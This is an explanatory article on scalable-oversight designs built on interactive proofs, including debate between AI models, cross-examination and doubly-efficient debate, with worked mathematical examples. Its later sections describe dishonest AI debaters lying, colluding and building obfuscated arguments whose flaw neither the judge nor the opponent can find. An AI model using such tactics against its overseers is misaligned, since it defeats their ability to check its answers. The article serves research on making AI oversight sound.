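# AI safety designs based on interactive proofs: how they work and how they compare

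## What is an interactive proof, and what would it do for AI safety?

An interactive proof is a procedure for checking a claim by questioning whoever makes it. The prover, which makes the claim, has great computing power but is not trusted. The verifier, which checks the claim, has modest computing power and follows the rules. It asks questions, usually chosen at random, and accepts the claim only if the answers pass its checks. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the idea in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Since 2018, some AI safety researchers have tried using an AI model as the prover, hoping to check work that people could not check on their own.

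### Work that nobody can read in full

Developers of language models have relied heavily on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated well. This requires raters who can tell good outputs from bad ones, which is hard when a model drafts a law or a long legal contract, an example given by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Single characters matter in such documents (misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars), so the trainer needs to know that every passage is correct. That depends on how a competent reader, in the worst case a judge in court, would interpret it. Experts could read the whole contract and judge it, but all that reading would produce a label for only one training example.

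*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A model reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no, for each law, to whether the company has broken it. The output is short, but checking it directly still requires reading all the pages.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI work that the supervisor could not check unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that are progressively harder to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the model to copy. There are others she can judge but not perform, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. On harder tasks, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for her to notice, and if somebody points out a flaw, that criticism may be flawed too.

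Go gives some reason for hope. No human player can advise AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on which move to make. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note, the program still reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, because it is easy to tell who won a finished game. A contract has no such final score, and the designs in this field are attempts to construct one.

### Completeness and soundness

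Goldwasser and colleagues compared a conventional proof to one "written down in a book" and an interactive proof to one "explained in class". A lecturer only has to answer the questions the class asks, whereas a writer has to answer every possible question in advance.

In their definition, the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can toss coins and must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The exchange counts as an interactive proof if it meets two conditions. *Completeness* means that an honest prover (one that follows the protocol) gets a true claim accepted with high probability. *Soundness* means that no prover, whatever it does, has more than a small probability of getting a false claim accepted.

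*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) states the conditions with explicit error rates. Let c be the largest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim from the honest prover, and s the largest probability that it accepts a false claim from any prover. The paper requires c + s < 1, which means that the acceptance rate for true claims, 1 − c, is higher than the acceptance rate for false ones, s. A gap is enough to start with, because the verifier can repeat the protocol and decide by the overall outcome, which shrinks the errors quickly. For instance, Guan and colleagues state their main theorem with a soundness error (s) of one in three, and ran their experiment at 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

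Soundness is much more demanding than completeness because it must hold for every possible prover, including those with strategies nobody has thought of, rather than for a single well-behaved one. This is the main attraction for AI safety, since the guarantee does not depend on what sort of machine the prover is. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier need only trust the randomness of its own coin tosses. If a protocol of this kind worked for an AI model, its developers could rely on an accepted answer without first settling what the model was trying to do. They would still learn nothing about the model's motives or its behaviour elsewhere.

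### A worked example with two graphs

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other, so showing the renaming proves that they match. Proving that two graphs differ is harder, because nobody knows a type of short written proof that works for every pair. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, published in full in 1991, gives an interactive proof that does.

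Take a pair small enough to picture. Graph A is a ring of six points. Graph B is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and in both every point touches two lines. The prover claims that their structures differ. One round then goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick A or B.
2. It shuffles the names of the points in the chosen graph and sends the result to the prover.
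3. The prover replies "A" or "B".
4. The verifier compares the reply with its coin, and rejects the claim if they disagree.

A shuffled ring is still a ring, so when the claim is true a prover with enough computing power answers correctly every time. The completeness error is zero. Now suppose that the claim is false, and B is really the same ring with its points named differently. A random shuffle of A and a random shuffle of B then produce exactly the same spread of possible graphs, and what the prover receives carries no trace of the coin. It can only guess, and it is right half the time. Its chance of surviving m rounds is 2⁻ᵐ, which for 20 rounds is one in 1,048,576. (Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all m graphs at once, with the same bound.)

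The verifier in this exchange only tosses coins, shuffles names and compares answers, which takes little computation even for large graphs. It never works out for itself whether the graphs differ, and it doesn't need to follow or even see the prover's reasoning. It must keep its coin tosses secret, because a prover that could see them would pass every round. The 1985 paper had already used the same method on numbers. To test the claim that x is not a square in a certain modular arithmetic, the verifier sends a mixture of random squares and random squares multiplied by x, and the prover has to say which are which.

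The verifier's coin tosses are essential. Goldreich and colleagues note that without them, interaction adds nothing, and only claims that already have short written proofs can be proved. The same is true if the soundness error must be exactly zero. Proving any further claims therefore requires accepting a small chance that the verifier is fooled, which better engineering can reduce but not eliminate.

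### Two strengths of soundness

The graph protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, because when the claim is false, the coin toss leaves no trace for the prover to recover. This is called *statistical* soundness. Many practical protocols offer only *computational* soundness, which holds against provers of limited power, usually those that run in polynomial time. Complexity theorists call such a protocol an "argument" and reserve "proof" for the statistical kind. In an argument, there are false claims that would pass, but the verifier is safe because finding one would take too long.

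Computational soundness normally rests on an unproved cryptographic assumption, for example that nobody can feasibly find two inputs for which a certain function gives the same output. Such an assumption is reasonable when the prover is an ordinary computer, but less so when the prover is an AI system that may become better at mathematics than the people who made the assumption. Guan and colleagues raise this worry and cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would yield a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which is very widely used. Even if those results are wrong, statistical soundness is a safer choice for a design meant for very capable models, where it is practical.

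### How hard a problem can a weak verifier check?

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve or check them. Four classes come up throughout the work on AI oversight.

| Class | What its problems have in common | One such problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time | Finding the shortest route between two towns on a road map |
| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer | Deciding whether a school can have a timetable without clashes |
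| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Deciding who wins a game of Go with a fixed limit on turns, if both sides play perfectly |
| NEXP | A proposed solution may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time | Deciding whether any setting of the inputs makes a circuit output "yes", when the circuit is too big to write out and exists only as a short recipe |

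Each class contains the one above it. Most computer scientists believe that each is also strictly larger, though this is unproved.

Complexity classes describe how much a given form of questioning extends what a verifier can check. A polynomial-time verifier that uses no randomness and receives a single message from the prover can check any problem in NP. If it can ask random questions over many rounds, it can check any problem in PSPACE, a result Adi Shamir published in 1992 that is usually written IP = PSPACE. With two provers that cannot talk to each other, it can check any problem in NEXP. Hammond and Adam-Day use the same classes to classify protocols between neural networks.

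Irving and colleagues use the scale as an analogy for human supervision. P stands for questions that the supervisor can answer herself, and NP for questions whose answers she can check once somebody shows them to her. PSPACE goes far beyond both, and covers questions whose full justification is an exponentially large tree of points and counterpoints. They do not expect any trainable model to solve everything in PSPACE, but they argue that the limit could in principle come from the model and its training rather than from what the supervisor can judge.

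### Human judgement as an oracle

Computer scientists already use proofs of this kind to check outsourced work. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard setting, in which a client sends a computation to a cloud server it does not trust and gets back a result with a proof attached. Checking the proof should take much less computation than redoing the work. The client has the program written out and only needs to check that the server ran it. Program verification deals with the separate problem of whether the program does what its owner wanted.

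The contract doesn't fit this picture well, because nobody has a program that computes whether a clause is acceptable. The only standard is what people would say if asked. Theorists handle this with an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it formally as a function from strings of some fixed length to a single bit. The computation to be checked is then a set of instructions that may consult the oracle along the way. For the contract, the instructions would be to split it into clauses, ask the oracle whether each clause means what the client intended, and combine the answers. An oracle can also stand for a search engine or a sensor reading, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses one to represent a database such as the web as well as human judgement. Its answers can also be random, which suits questions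 on which people are undecided.

Treating a person as a black box is a modest assumption, since we can ask her questions but can't write her down as a circuit and do algebra on it. The classical proof of IP = PSPACE requires that algebra, and the theorem fails when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. This failure led theorists to debate between two provers.

The model also lets us measure how much human judgement a protocol needs by counting the verifier's queries to the oracle. Each of these queries requires a judgement from a real person. When the prover queries the oracle, the AI model only predicts what a person would say, based on what it learned in training. Most of the theory is about keeping the number of verifier queries small as the computation grows.

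### Who plays which part

The prover is always one or two AI models, but the verifier varies more. In Hammond and Adam-Day's running example, the verifier is a weaker but trusted AI model that questions a powerful model about code the powerful model has written. The weaker model could not have solved the programming task itself, and the task description relies too heavily on ordinary language and background knowledge for standard formal verification tools to work. In the theoretical work on contracts, the verifier is an efficient algorithm that asks people for a few judgements, so the human is strictly speaking the oracle.

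*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies the more everyday case of a user questioning one model about its answer. Here the human is the verifier and may carry out a check wrongly. The guarantees therefore depend on how often a single check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out, and both rates must be supplied for each application. The graph protocol doesn't have to allow for human error, since a computer can be relied on to shuffle names correctly.

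Designs also differ in when the questioning takes place. It can happen during training, where the verifier's verdict serves as the label or reward, or during use. Irving and colleagues planned debate mainly for training, and let the finished model answer without any debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the debate running after training but without human judges, and trust one model's output as long as the other does not point out a flaw. Questioning during use tests the answer at hand, but it has to be repeated for every answer. Questioning only during training avoids that repeated work, but trust in any later answer then depends on the model still behaving well in cases that no one checked.

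Researchers have developed four families of such designs. In debate, two models with opposed goals argue before a judge. In single-prover protocols, such as those of Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues, a verifier checks one untrusted model that has no opponent. In prover-verifier games, developers train two models against each other, one to convince and the other to judge correctly. Self-proving models learn to accompany each answer with a proof that satisfies a fixed checking program.

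## Why does a human judge call for two competing provers?

Shamir proved that one prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE by rewriting each problem as algebra and testing it at random points. This technique fails when the judge is a person, and adding a competing prover avoids that difficulty.

### Checking a huge sum at one random point

The technique, called the *sum-check protocol*, lets a prover convince a verifier of a sum's total even when the sum has far too many terms for the verifier to add up. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published it in 1990, and Shamir soon extended it to all of PSPACE.

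For example, suppose the variables x, y and z can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the prover claims that the formula "(x or y) and z" is true for 3 of the 8 possible settings. The parties first turn the formula into a polynomial by replacing "a and b" with ab, "a or b" with a + b − ab, and "not a" with 1 − a. This gives g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z, which equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false, so the count is the sum of g over the eight settings. Unlike the formula, g also has a value when the variables are numbers other than 0 and 1, such as x = 7. The parties do the arithmetic modulo a prime number, say 101, so that numbers wrap round to 0 after 100.

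1. The prover adds up g over the four settings of y and z and sends the result as a polynomial in x. An honest prover sends x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. The polynomial gives 8 there, so the prover must now show that g adds up to 8 over the settings of y and z when x = 7.
3. The prover sends 7 − 6y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 1, which add up to 8. The verifier picks y = 5, which gives −23.
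4. The prover sends −23z, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −23. The verifier picks z = 4, which gives −92, or 9 modulo 101.
5. The verifier works out g(7, 5, 4) for itself. It gets (7 + 5 − 35) × 4 = −92, and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 4. It could not have sent x + 1, whose values add up to 3, so it would have had to send a different straight line (the verifier rejects anything more complicated). Two different lines meet in at most one point. Unless the verifier picks that point, the prover must defend another false claim about a smaller sum, and in the last step the verifier exposes the false claim with its own calculation. The prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 3 in 101, and a larger prime makes it negligible. With n variables the sum has 2ⁿ terms, but the verifier needs only n rounds and one evaluation of g.

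Shamir's extension covers formulas that alternate "there is" and "for every", which can express any PSPACE problem. "For every" becomes a product, "there is" becomes the polynomial version of "or", and extra steps keep the polynomials from getting too complicated.

### A question nobody can put to a person

Now let x, y and z pick out one of eight contract clauses, and let the formula depend on whether the client would accept that clause. The client can read clause (0, 1, 1) and give an opinion. But in the last step the verifier needs a value at (7, 5, 4), and there is no such clause. A polynomial can match the client's opinions on all eight clauses and also have a value at (7, 5, 4), but to compute that value the verifier would need the client's opinion on every clause, which the protocol was meant to avoid.

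No other technique can repair this in general. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, considered an oracle whose yes-or-no answers come from coin tosses, and asked whether it answers yes to an odd number of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit questions. A machine with little memory can settle this by going through the questions one at a time and tracking whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so the problem is in PSPACE. Changing the oracle's answer to a single question flips the correct verdict, but the verifier will almost certainly not notice. If n is 100 and the verifier asks a million questions, its chance of asking the changed one is typically less than one in 10²⁴. The prover can therefore convince the verifier of the original verdict just as well after the change, when that verdict is false. Chang and colleagues proved that for almost all oracles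 no one-prover protocol solves the problem, and extended the result to several provers that cooperate but cannot talk to each other.

The result depends on what counts as a proof. Chang and colleagues also define a variant in which the verifier only has to accept true claims more than half the time and false ones less than half the time, with no minimum gap between the two rates. One prover then suffices for PSPACE with every oracle. This helps little in practice, because the gap can be so small that no feasible number of repetitions would reveal it.

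A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when all parties can consult any oracle. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have proposed a heuristic that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. They caution that they have not defined exactly what makes a result non-relativising, and that somebody may yet find a useful exception, which they would welcome because non-relativising techniques are often stronger. They also limit the heuristic to cases where the verifier is something like a person, since a fixed checking program can be written out as a circuit, which makes other techniques available. Nor do they consider relativising sufficient, because an oracle open to all parties represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of a machine's intuition.

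The impossibility result applies to PSPACE as a whole, and Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues have since designed one-prover protocols that work with an oracle under extra conditions. The 2018 proposal was to add a second prover to oppose the first.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two AI models debate before a human judge. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one and neither is forced to lie.

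"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, advising a human judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers at first because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A full justification would be an enormous tree of every point and counterpoint, including beaches and the weather in February. The debate follows only one path down this tree, and each side steers it towards the weakest point in the other's case. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she has in effect admitted that she can't defend Alaska, and she should lose.

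The mathematical version replaces the holiday with a formula. Suppose Alice claims that a contract has a wording x such that, for every event y, there is a remedy z that the client would accept. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z), where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and φ is the client's verdict on one combination. With two options for each variable there are eight combinations. Suppose that the client, if asked, would answer as follows:

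| Wording x | Event y | Remedy z = 0 | Remedy z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no |

Alice chooses the wording, Bob chooses the event, and Alice chooses the remedy. The judge then asks the client about that one combination, and Alice wins if the client says yes. Her claim is true here, and she can guarantee a win by choosing wording 1, because she then has a good remedy for either event. With wording 0, Bob would choose event 0 and win. Suppose instead that the client would also refuse remedy 1 under wording 1 and event 0. Alice's claim would then be false, and Bob could win by choosing event 0 whatever Alice did. If both play perfectly, the winner is always the one who is right, and the client answers one question instead of eight. With 30 variables, the client would still answer one question, instead of more than a billion.

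Any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula of this kind with a polynomial number of variables, so debate with a polynomial-time judge can solve all of them. It can't solve any others, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins by trying every sequence of moves in turn. The proof uses no algebra, and the judge only asks about a combination that exists, so the result holds with any oracle.

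Both protocols end with the verifier evaluating the formula at a single point. In the sum-check protocol, the point is chosen at random from a large range of numbers that mean nothing to a person. In debate, an opponent chooses it from questions that are meaningful to a person, looking for the one most damaging to the prover's claim. Debate's guarantee is weaker, because it is sound only if the opponent is able and willing to find the flaw, whereas the sum-check protocol is sound whatever the prover does. If Bob overlooks event 0, or colludes with Alice, her false claim passes.

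Debaters can also find a disputed step by repeated halving. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. If Alice says 169, she must also say how many there are up to 500, and her numbers will be wrong for at least one half of the range. Bob says which half, Alice splits that half, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The same method can check a simulation of exponentially many steps if the simulation is deterministic and each state is small enough to write down.

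### The experiment with handwritten digits

Some questions are too large to show to the judge. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of the material, provided the parts are genuine. Their one experiment tested this with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images.

Before the debates, the researchers trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise digits from 4 or 6 randomly chosen non-blank pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with 4 pixels and 59.4% with 6. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. At the start, the honest player announced the correct digit and the liar announced a wrong one. They then took turns revealing one non-blank pixel each until the judge had seen 4 or 6, and the player whose digit the judge rated higher won. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge freely, so the experiment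 approximated perfect play. The liar could also try all nine wrong digits, and was counted as the winner for that image if any of them succeeded.

The honest player won on 85.2% of images with 4 pixels and 88.9% with 6. These figures somewhat overstate debate's advantage, because the judge chose between two digits in the debate but among all ten in the baseline. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one of the ten. This comparison is fairer, and the gains were smaller, from 48.2% to 59.7% with 4 pixels and from 59.4% to 74.4% with 6. Moving second was an advantage. With 4 pixels and no commitment, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0% of the time.

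Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only non-blank pixels, so an honest player couldn't show an empty space where an 8 would have a stroke.

The result supports the idea that an honest player with more information can guide a limited judge. The experiment involved no people or language, so we can learn little from it about either. Later experiments used both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate has worked better than a single persuasive adviser when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, with smaller gains in areas such as mathematics and coding.

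### Cross-examination

Debate as described so far can't handle an argument about an object too large to describe to the judge. People run into a version of this problem with ordinary words. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four), because three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. He lists 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first part, and 5 and 7 if challenged on the second. Each answer is defensible, because he has changed what "between" means. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano saw dishonest debaters do this repeatedly when they and their colleagues had people debate physics problems, and in 2020 they proposed a remedy called *cross-examination*.

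An AI debater can be copied, so Bob can cross-examine copies of Alice that have not seen the later parts of the debate or the questions put to other copies. If the copies agree on the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "between", Bob attacks whichever half of the argument is false under that meaning. If they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. Alice therefore has to settle the details of her argument before she knows where Bob will attack.

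This extends debate from PSPACE problems to NEXP problems. The NEXP problem in the table of complexity classes is to decide whether any setting of the inputs makes a circuit output "yes", when the circuit is too big to write out. Alice says there is such a setting. A full solution would list the value on every wire of the circuit, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ values, which is too many for any debate to include. Bob instead asks separate copies of Alice for the values at one gate, one wire per copy. Since no copy knows what the others were asked, each answer can depend only on the wire, as if Alice had written the whole list in advance. If no valid solution exists, that list must contain an error somewhere. Bob finds it, and the judge checks that one gate. Naming a wire takes only 100 bits, so the judge has very little to read.

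However, Bob has to find one error among 2¹⁰⁰ values. Barnes and Christiano's argument also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, so that Bob can predict what Alice's copies will say. They suspected that the game might have no stable outcome in training, because each debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies.

The table compares what it takes to reach each class with and without requiring the proof to relativise. RE, the largest class, contains every problem for which some program will eventually confirm a "yes" answer, with no time limit.

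| Class | If the proof need not relativise | If it must relativise |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers that cannot talk to each other | Two competing provers that can cross-examine each other |
| RE | Two provers that share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers that can point to places in a table of unlimited size |

The last row has no practical use, because no computer has unlimited memory. The other two rows show the same trade-off. The provers in the middle column may all lie, and may even have planned their lies together, while those in the right-hand column must truly oppose each other and play perfectly.

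Cross-examination has since acquired a narrower meaning. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the cross-examiner is a second debater who accepts or challenges each step of the first debater's computation, and no copies are involved. Some newer protocols also omit direct counterarguments. UK AISI's list of open problems includes adding counterarguments, and then cross-examination, back to these protocols without losing their other advantages.

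### How much does the judge have to read?

Irving and colleagues suggested saving human judges' time by training a model to predict their verdicts, so that people would judge only some of the debates. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much a judge must read in a single debate. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that the judge must inspect, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict.

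Their main construction uses the narrower kind of cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of s two-input logic gates can answer a question.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, ending with the circuit's output.
2. Bob either accepts this or points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob means, looks up the value Alice gave for it and the values of its two inputs, and checks that they fit.

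If Alice's final answer is false, she must have got at least one gate wrong, and Bob can point to that gate. He can't point to an error if everything she wrote is correct. Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, and the judge reads three more, for a total of log₂ s + 3. For a circuit with 1,024 gates, that is 13 bits.

The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, Alice can write out the computation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The judge then checks one step instead of doing the whole computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for any problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input.

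The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different places across all the values those bits could take. If the answer depends on all n input bits, k must therefore be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most three bits.

The number of queries needed rises with the complexity of the problem, though very slowly. The formula given by Brown-Cohen and colleagues yields 23 queries for a circuit with a million gates and 43 for one with a trillion. They say that around 20 queries suffice for a million-bit input however complex the problem is, but that figure is the minimum for an input of that size.

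The count also ignores the length of the transcript, which has no limit. In the construction, Alice writes out every gate. The result further assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everybody knows the circuit the judge would use. The second assumption would be false if the judge were a large language model whose workings are opaque. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise both points, and they leave open whether debates between real language models would show the same pattern.

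Counting the bits a judge reads doesn't measure how much human judgement a protocol needs, which is probably the largest omission for a design built around that judgement. Checking whether a logic gate is correct requires no such judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead counts how often a protocol consults the human-judgement oracle. A protocol could require little by one measure and a lot by the other, for instance if the judge read only a few bits but each referred to a clause that took an expert an hour to assess.

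### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

The theorems about debate assume perfect play. For real debaters, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters will be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that models can learn this strategy by playing against themselves. They also hope that the resulting models will be about as capable as ones trained with no safety measures.

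The argument for the claim is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might look at, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues saw this in informal games between people. Two players looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge couldn't see, and each could reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, has to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green just above or below the spot, and Bob needs another lie. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult once the players knew the game, but they ran no formal trial.

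Photographs are a favourable case, though, because the judge can settle a dispute by looking at a pixel. On other questions, the judge may already believe the lie. Irving and colleagues point to belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion. A truthful debater may also have to rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

The opponent also has to be able to find the flaw. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that without perfect play, debate covers only problems whose answers a polynomial-time human could verify, which is far short of PSPACE. A dishonest debater may also be able to construct an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate. Even if an honest opponent knows that the conclusion is false, they then cannot show the judge where the argument goes wrong.

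## What if the debaters' computing power is limited?

The theorem that debate can settle every PSPACE problem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater always knows which step of a false argument to attack. Real models don't have this power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion follows only if every step is true, and one of them is false. Bob has worked out the right answer by a different method, so he knows there is a mistake, but neither he nor Alice can tell where it is. The judge has time to check only one step.

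If the debate proceeds by repeated halving, Bob has to say in each round which half of the remaining argument contains the mistake. He can only guess, so in a 1,000-step argument, which takes about ten rounds, he has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the false step. If he misses it, the judge checks a true step and Alice wins. Reaching the false step with 95% probability would take about 3,000 debates, which is more work for the judge than checking all 1,000 steps directly.

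Bob might tell the judge that the argument must contain a mistake, although he can't locate it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) explains why the judge can't rely on this. If all 1,000 steps are true and Bob is the liar, he can make the same objection. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who calls a mistake unlikely, another who calls it likely, and a step that turns out to be fine. Siding with Bob would make every long and delicate true argument fail, while siding with Alice would let obfuscated arguments succeed. The judge could tell the two cases apart if an honest Alice could show that Bob would have found any mistake in her argument, but she may not know whether that is true, or may be unable to convey it to the judge.

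For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong, but to choose an interval that contains a factor, he would have to factor x, and the widely used RSA encryption system relies on nobody being able to do that. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that searching for factors is much harder than following a proof that the test works, and could distrust arguments that depend on such a search.

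They were more worried by debates about physics problems, such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. In their recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that would support her answer, sounds like something an honest debater would assert, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. She defends that subclaim in the same way, and keeps going until she is either defending something true or has collected several false premises that she is allowed to assume, from which she can argue for almost anything.

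Honest arguments on the same questions didn't look reassuringly different. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two, and each had around 30 points with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement on any final point was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a point to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably unreasonable to ask.

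The problem is likely to be worst where a model knows something from experience. An expert may recognise the answer to a physics problem because she has solved hundreds like it, but a layperson needs an explicit argument, and the expert's experience may not help her find a mistake in one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between computationally limited models reaches only *MA*, the class of problems for which a prover can give a proof in a single message and an efficient verifier can check it using coin tosses. They had hoped to reach NEXP with cross-examination.

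They did see two kinds of argument that a judge could still trust. One is short enough for a search to find any mistake. The other is robust, meaning its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Theorists have since built protocols around both.

### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscation by having Alice write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time. Bob reads all of it and challenges a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice writes 1,000 steps, Bob has 1,000 steps to check, which is about as much work as writing them. For an argument of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The protocol is called *doubly efficient* because the work stays manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. The dishonest debater can't win even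 with unlimited computing power.

If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the protocol would be the same as the circuit game, in which Bob points to one bad gate. But people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as a random process, in which a person is picked at random and asked for her opinion. In their example, a researcher wants to combine all the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step in her plan is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Reasonable people will disagree about some of the studies, and if Alice could choose which opinion to follow each time, she could steer the analysis towards any conclusion she liked.

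The protocol prevents this by making her commit to probabilities. For each step of the plan:

1. Alice reports the probability that a person would say yes. For instance, she reports 0.75 for "this study has a clear flaw".
2. Alice and Bob jointly draw a random number between 0 and 1. An independent copy of each debater supplies one number, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. If the copies supply 0.62 and 0.90, the sum is 1.52 and the result is 0.52.
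3. If the result is at most the reported probability, the step's answer is yes. Here 0.52 is below 0.75, so the analysis leaves the study out.
4. Bob can accept the step or challenge it. A challenge ends the debate.
5. After a challenge, the judge puts that one question to many people. If the share who say yes is close enough to Alice's figure, she wins, and otherwise Bob does.

If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the final answer that Alice's steps produce. The joint draw is fair as long as one debater is honest, because adding a uniformly random number to any other number and keeping only the fractional part gives a uniformly random result. The copies don't communicate, so neither can choose its number in response to the other's.

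Small errors in the probabilities can still accumulate. Over a computation of T steps, an error of about 1/T in each probability could change the final answer completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to satisfy a *Lipschitz condition*. Let M be the plan, O the true human judgement and O′ any other pattern of judgement. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every such O′,

|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K × D,

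where D is the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes on any single question. (Strictly, the left-hand side is also the largest such difference over all inputs.) Taking the average of a population's answers meets the condition with a small K, because a slight error about each person moves the average only slightly. Asking whether an odd number of people said yes does not, since one person's change of mind reverses the result.

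The theorem promises that the judge needs a number of human judgements that depends on K but not on T. For a constant K, that number stays the same whether the plan has a thousand steps or a billion. It can be a very large constant. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect r = 192 d² log 100 judgements on the challenged step, where the logarithm is the natural one. For K = 1:

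r = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

Doubling K quadruples this to about 80 million. The number is so large mainly because of the precision the judge needs. Alice's figure counts as wrong if it differs from the sampled share by 1/(4d), which is one in 600 here. Even an ordinary opinion poll needs about 350,000 respondents for a 95% margin of error that small. The constants also aren't final. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a computer-checked version of the proof with different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those. A single run guarantees only that the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, so greater confidence takes repeated runs.

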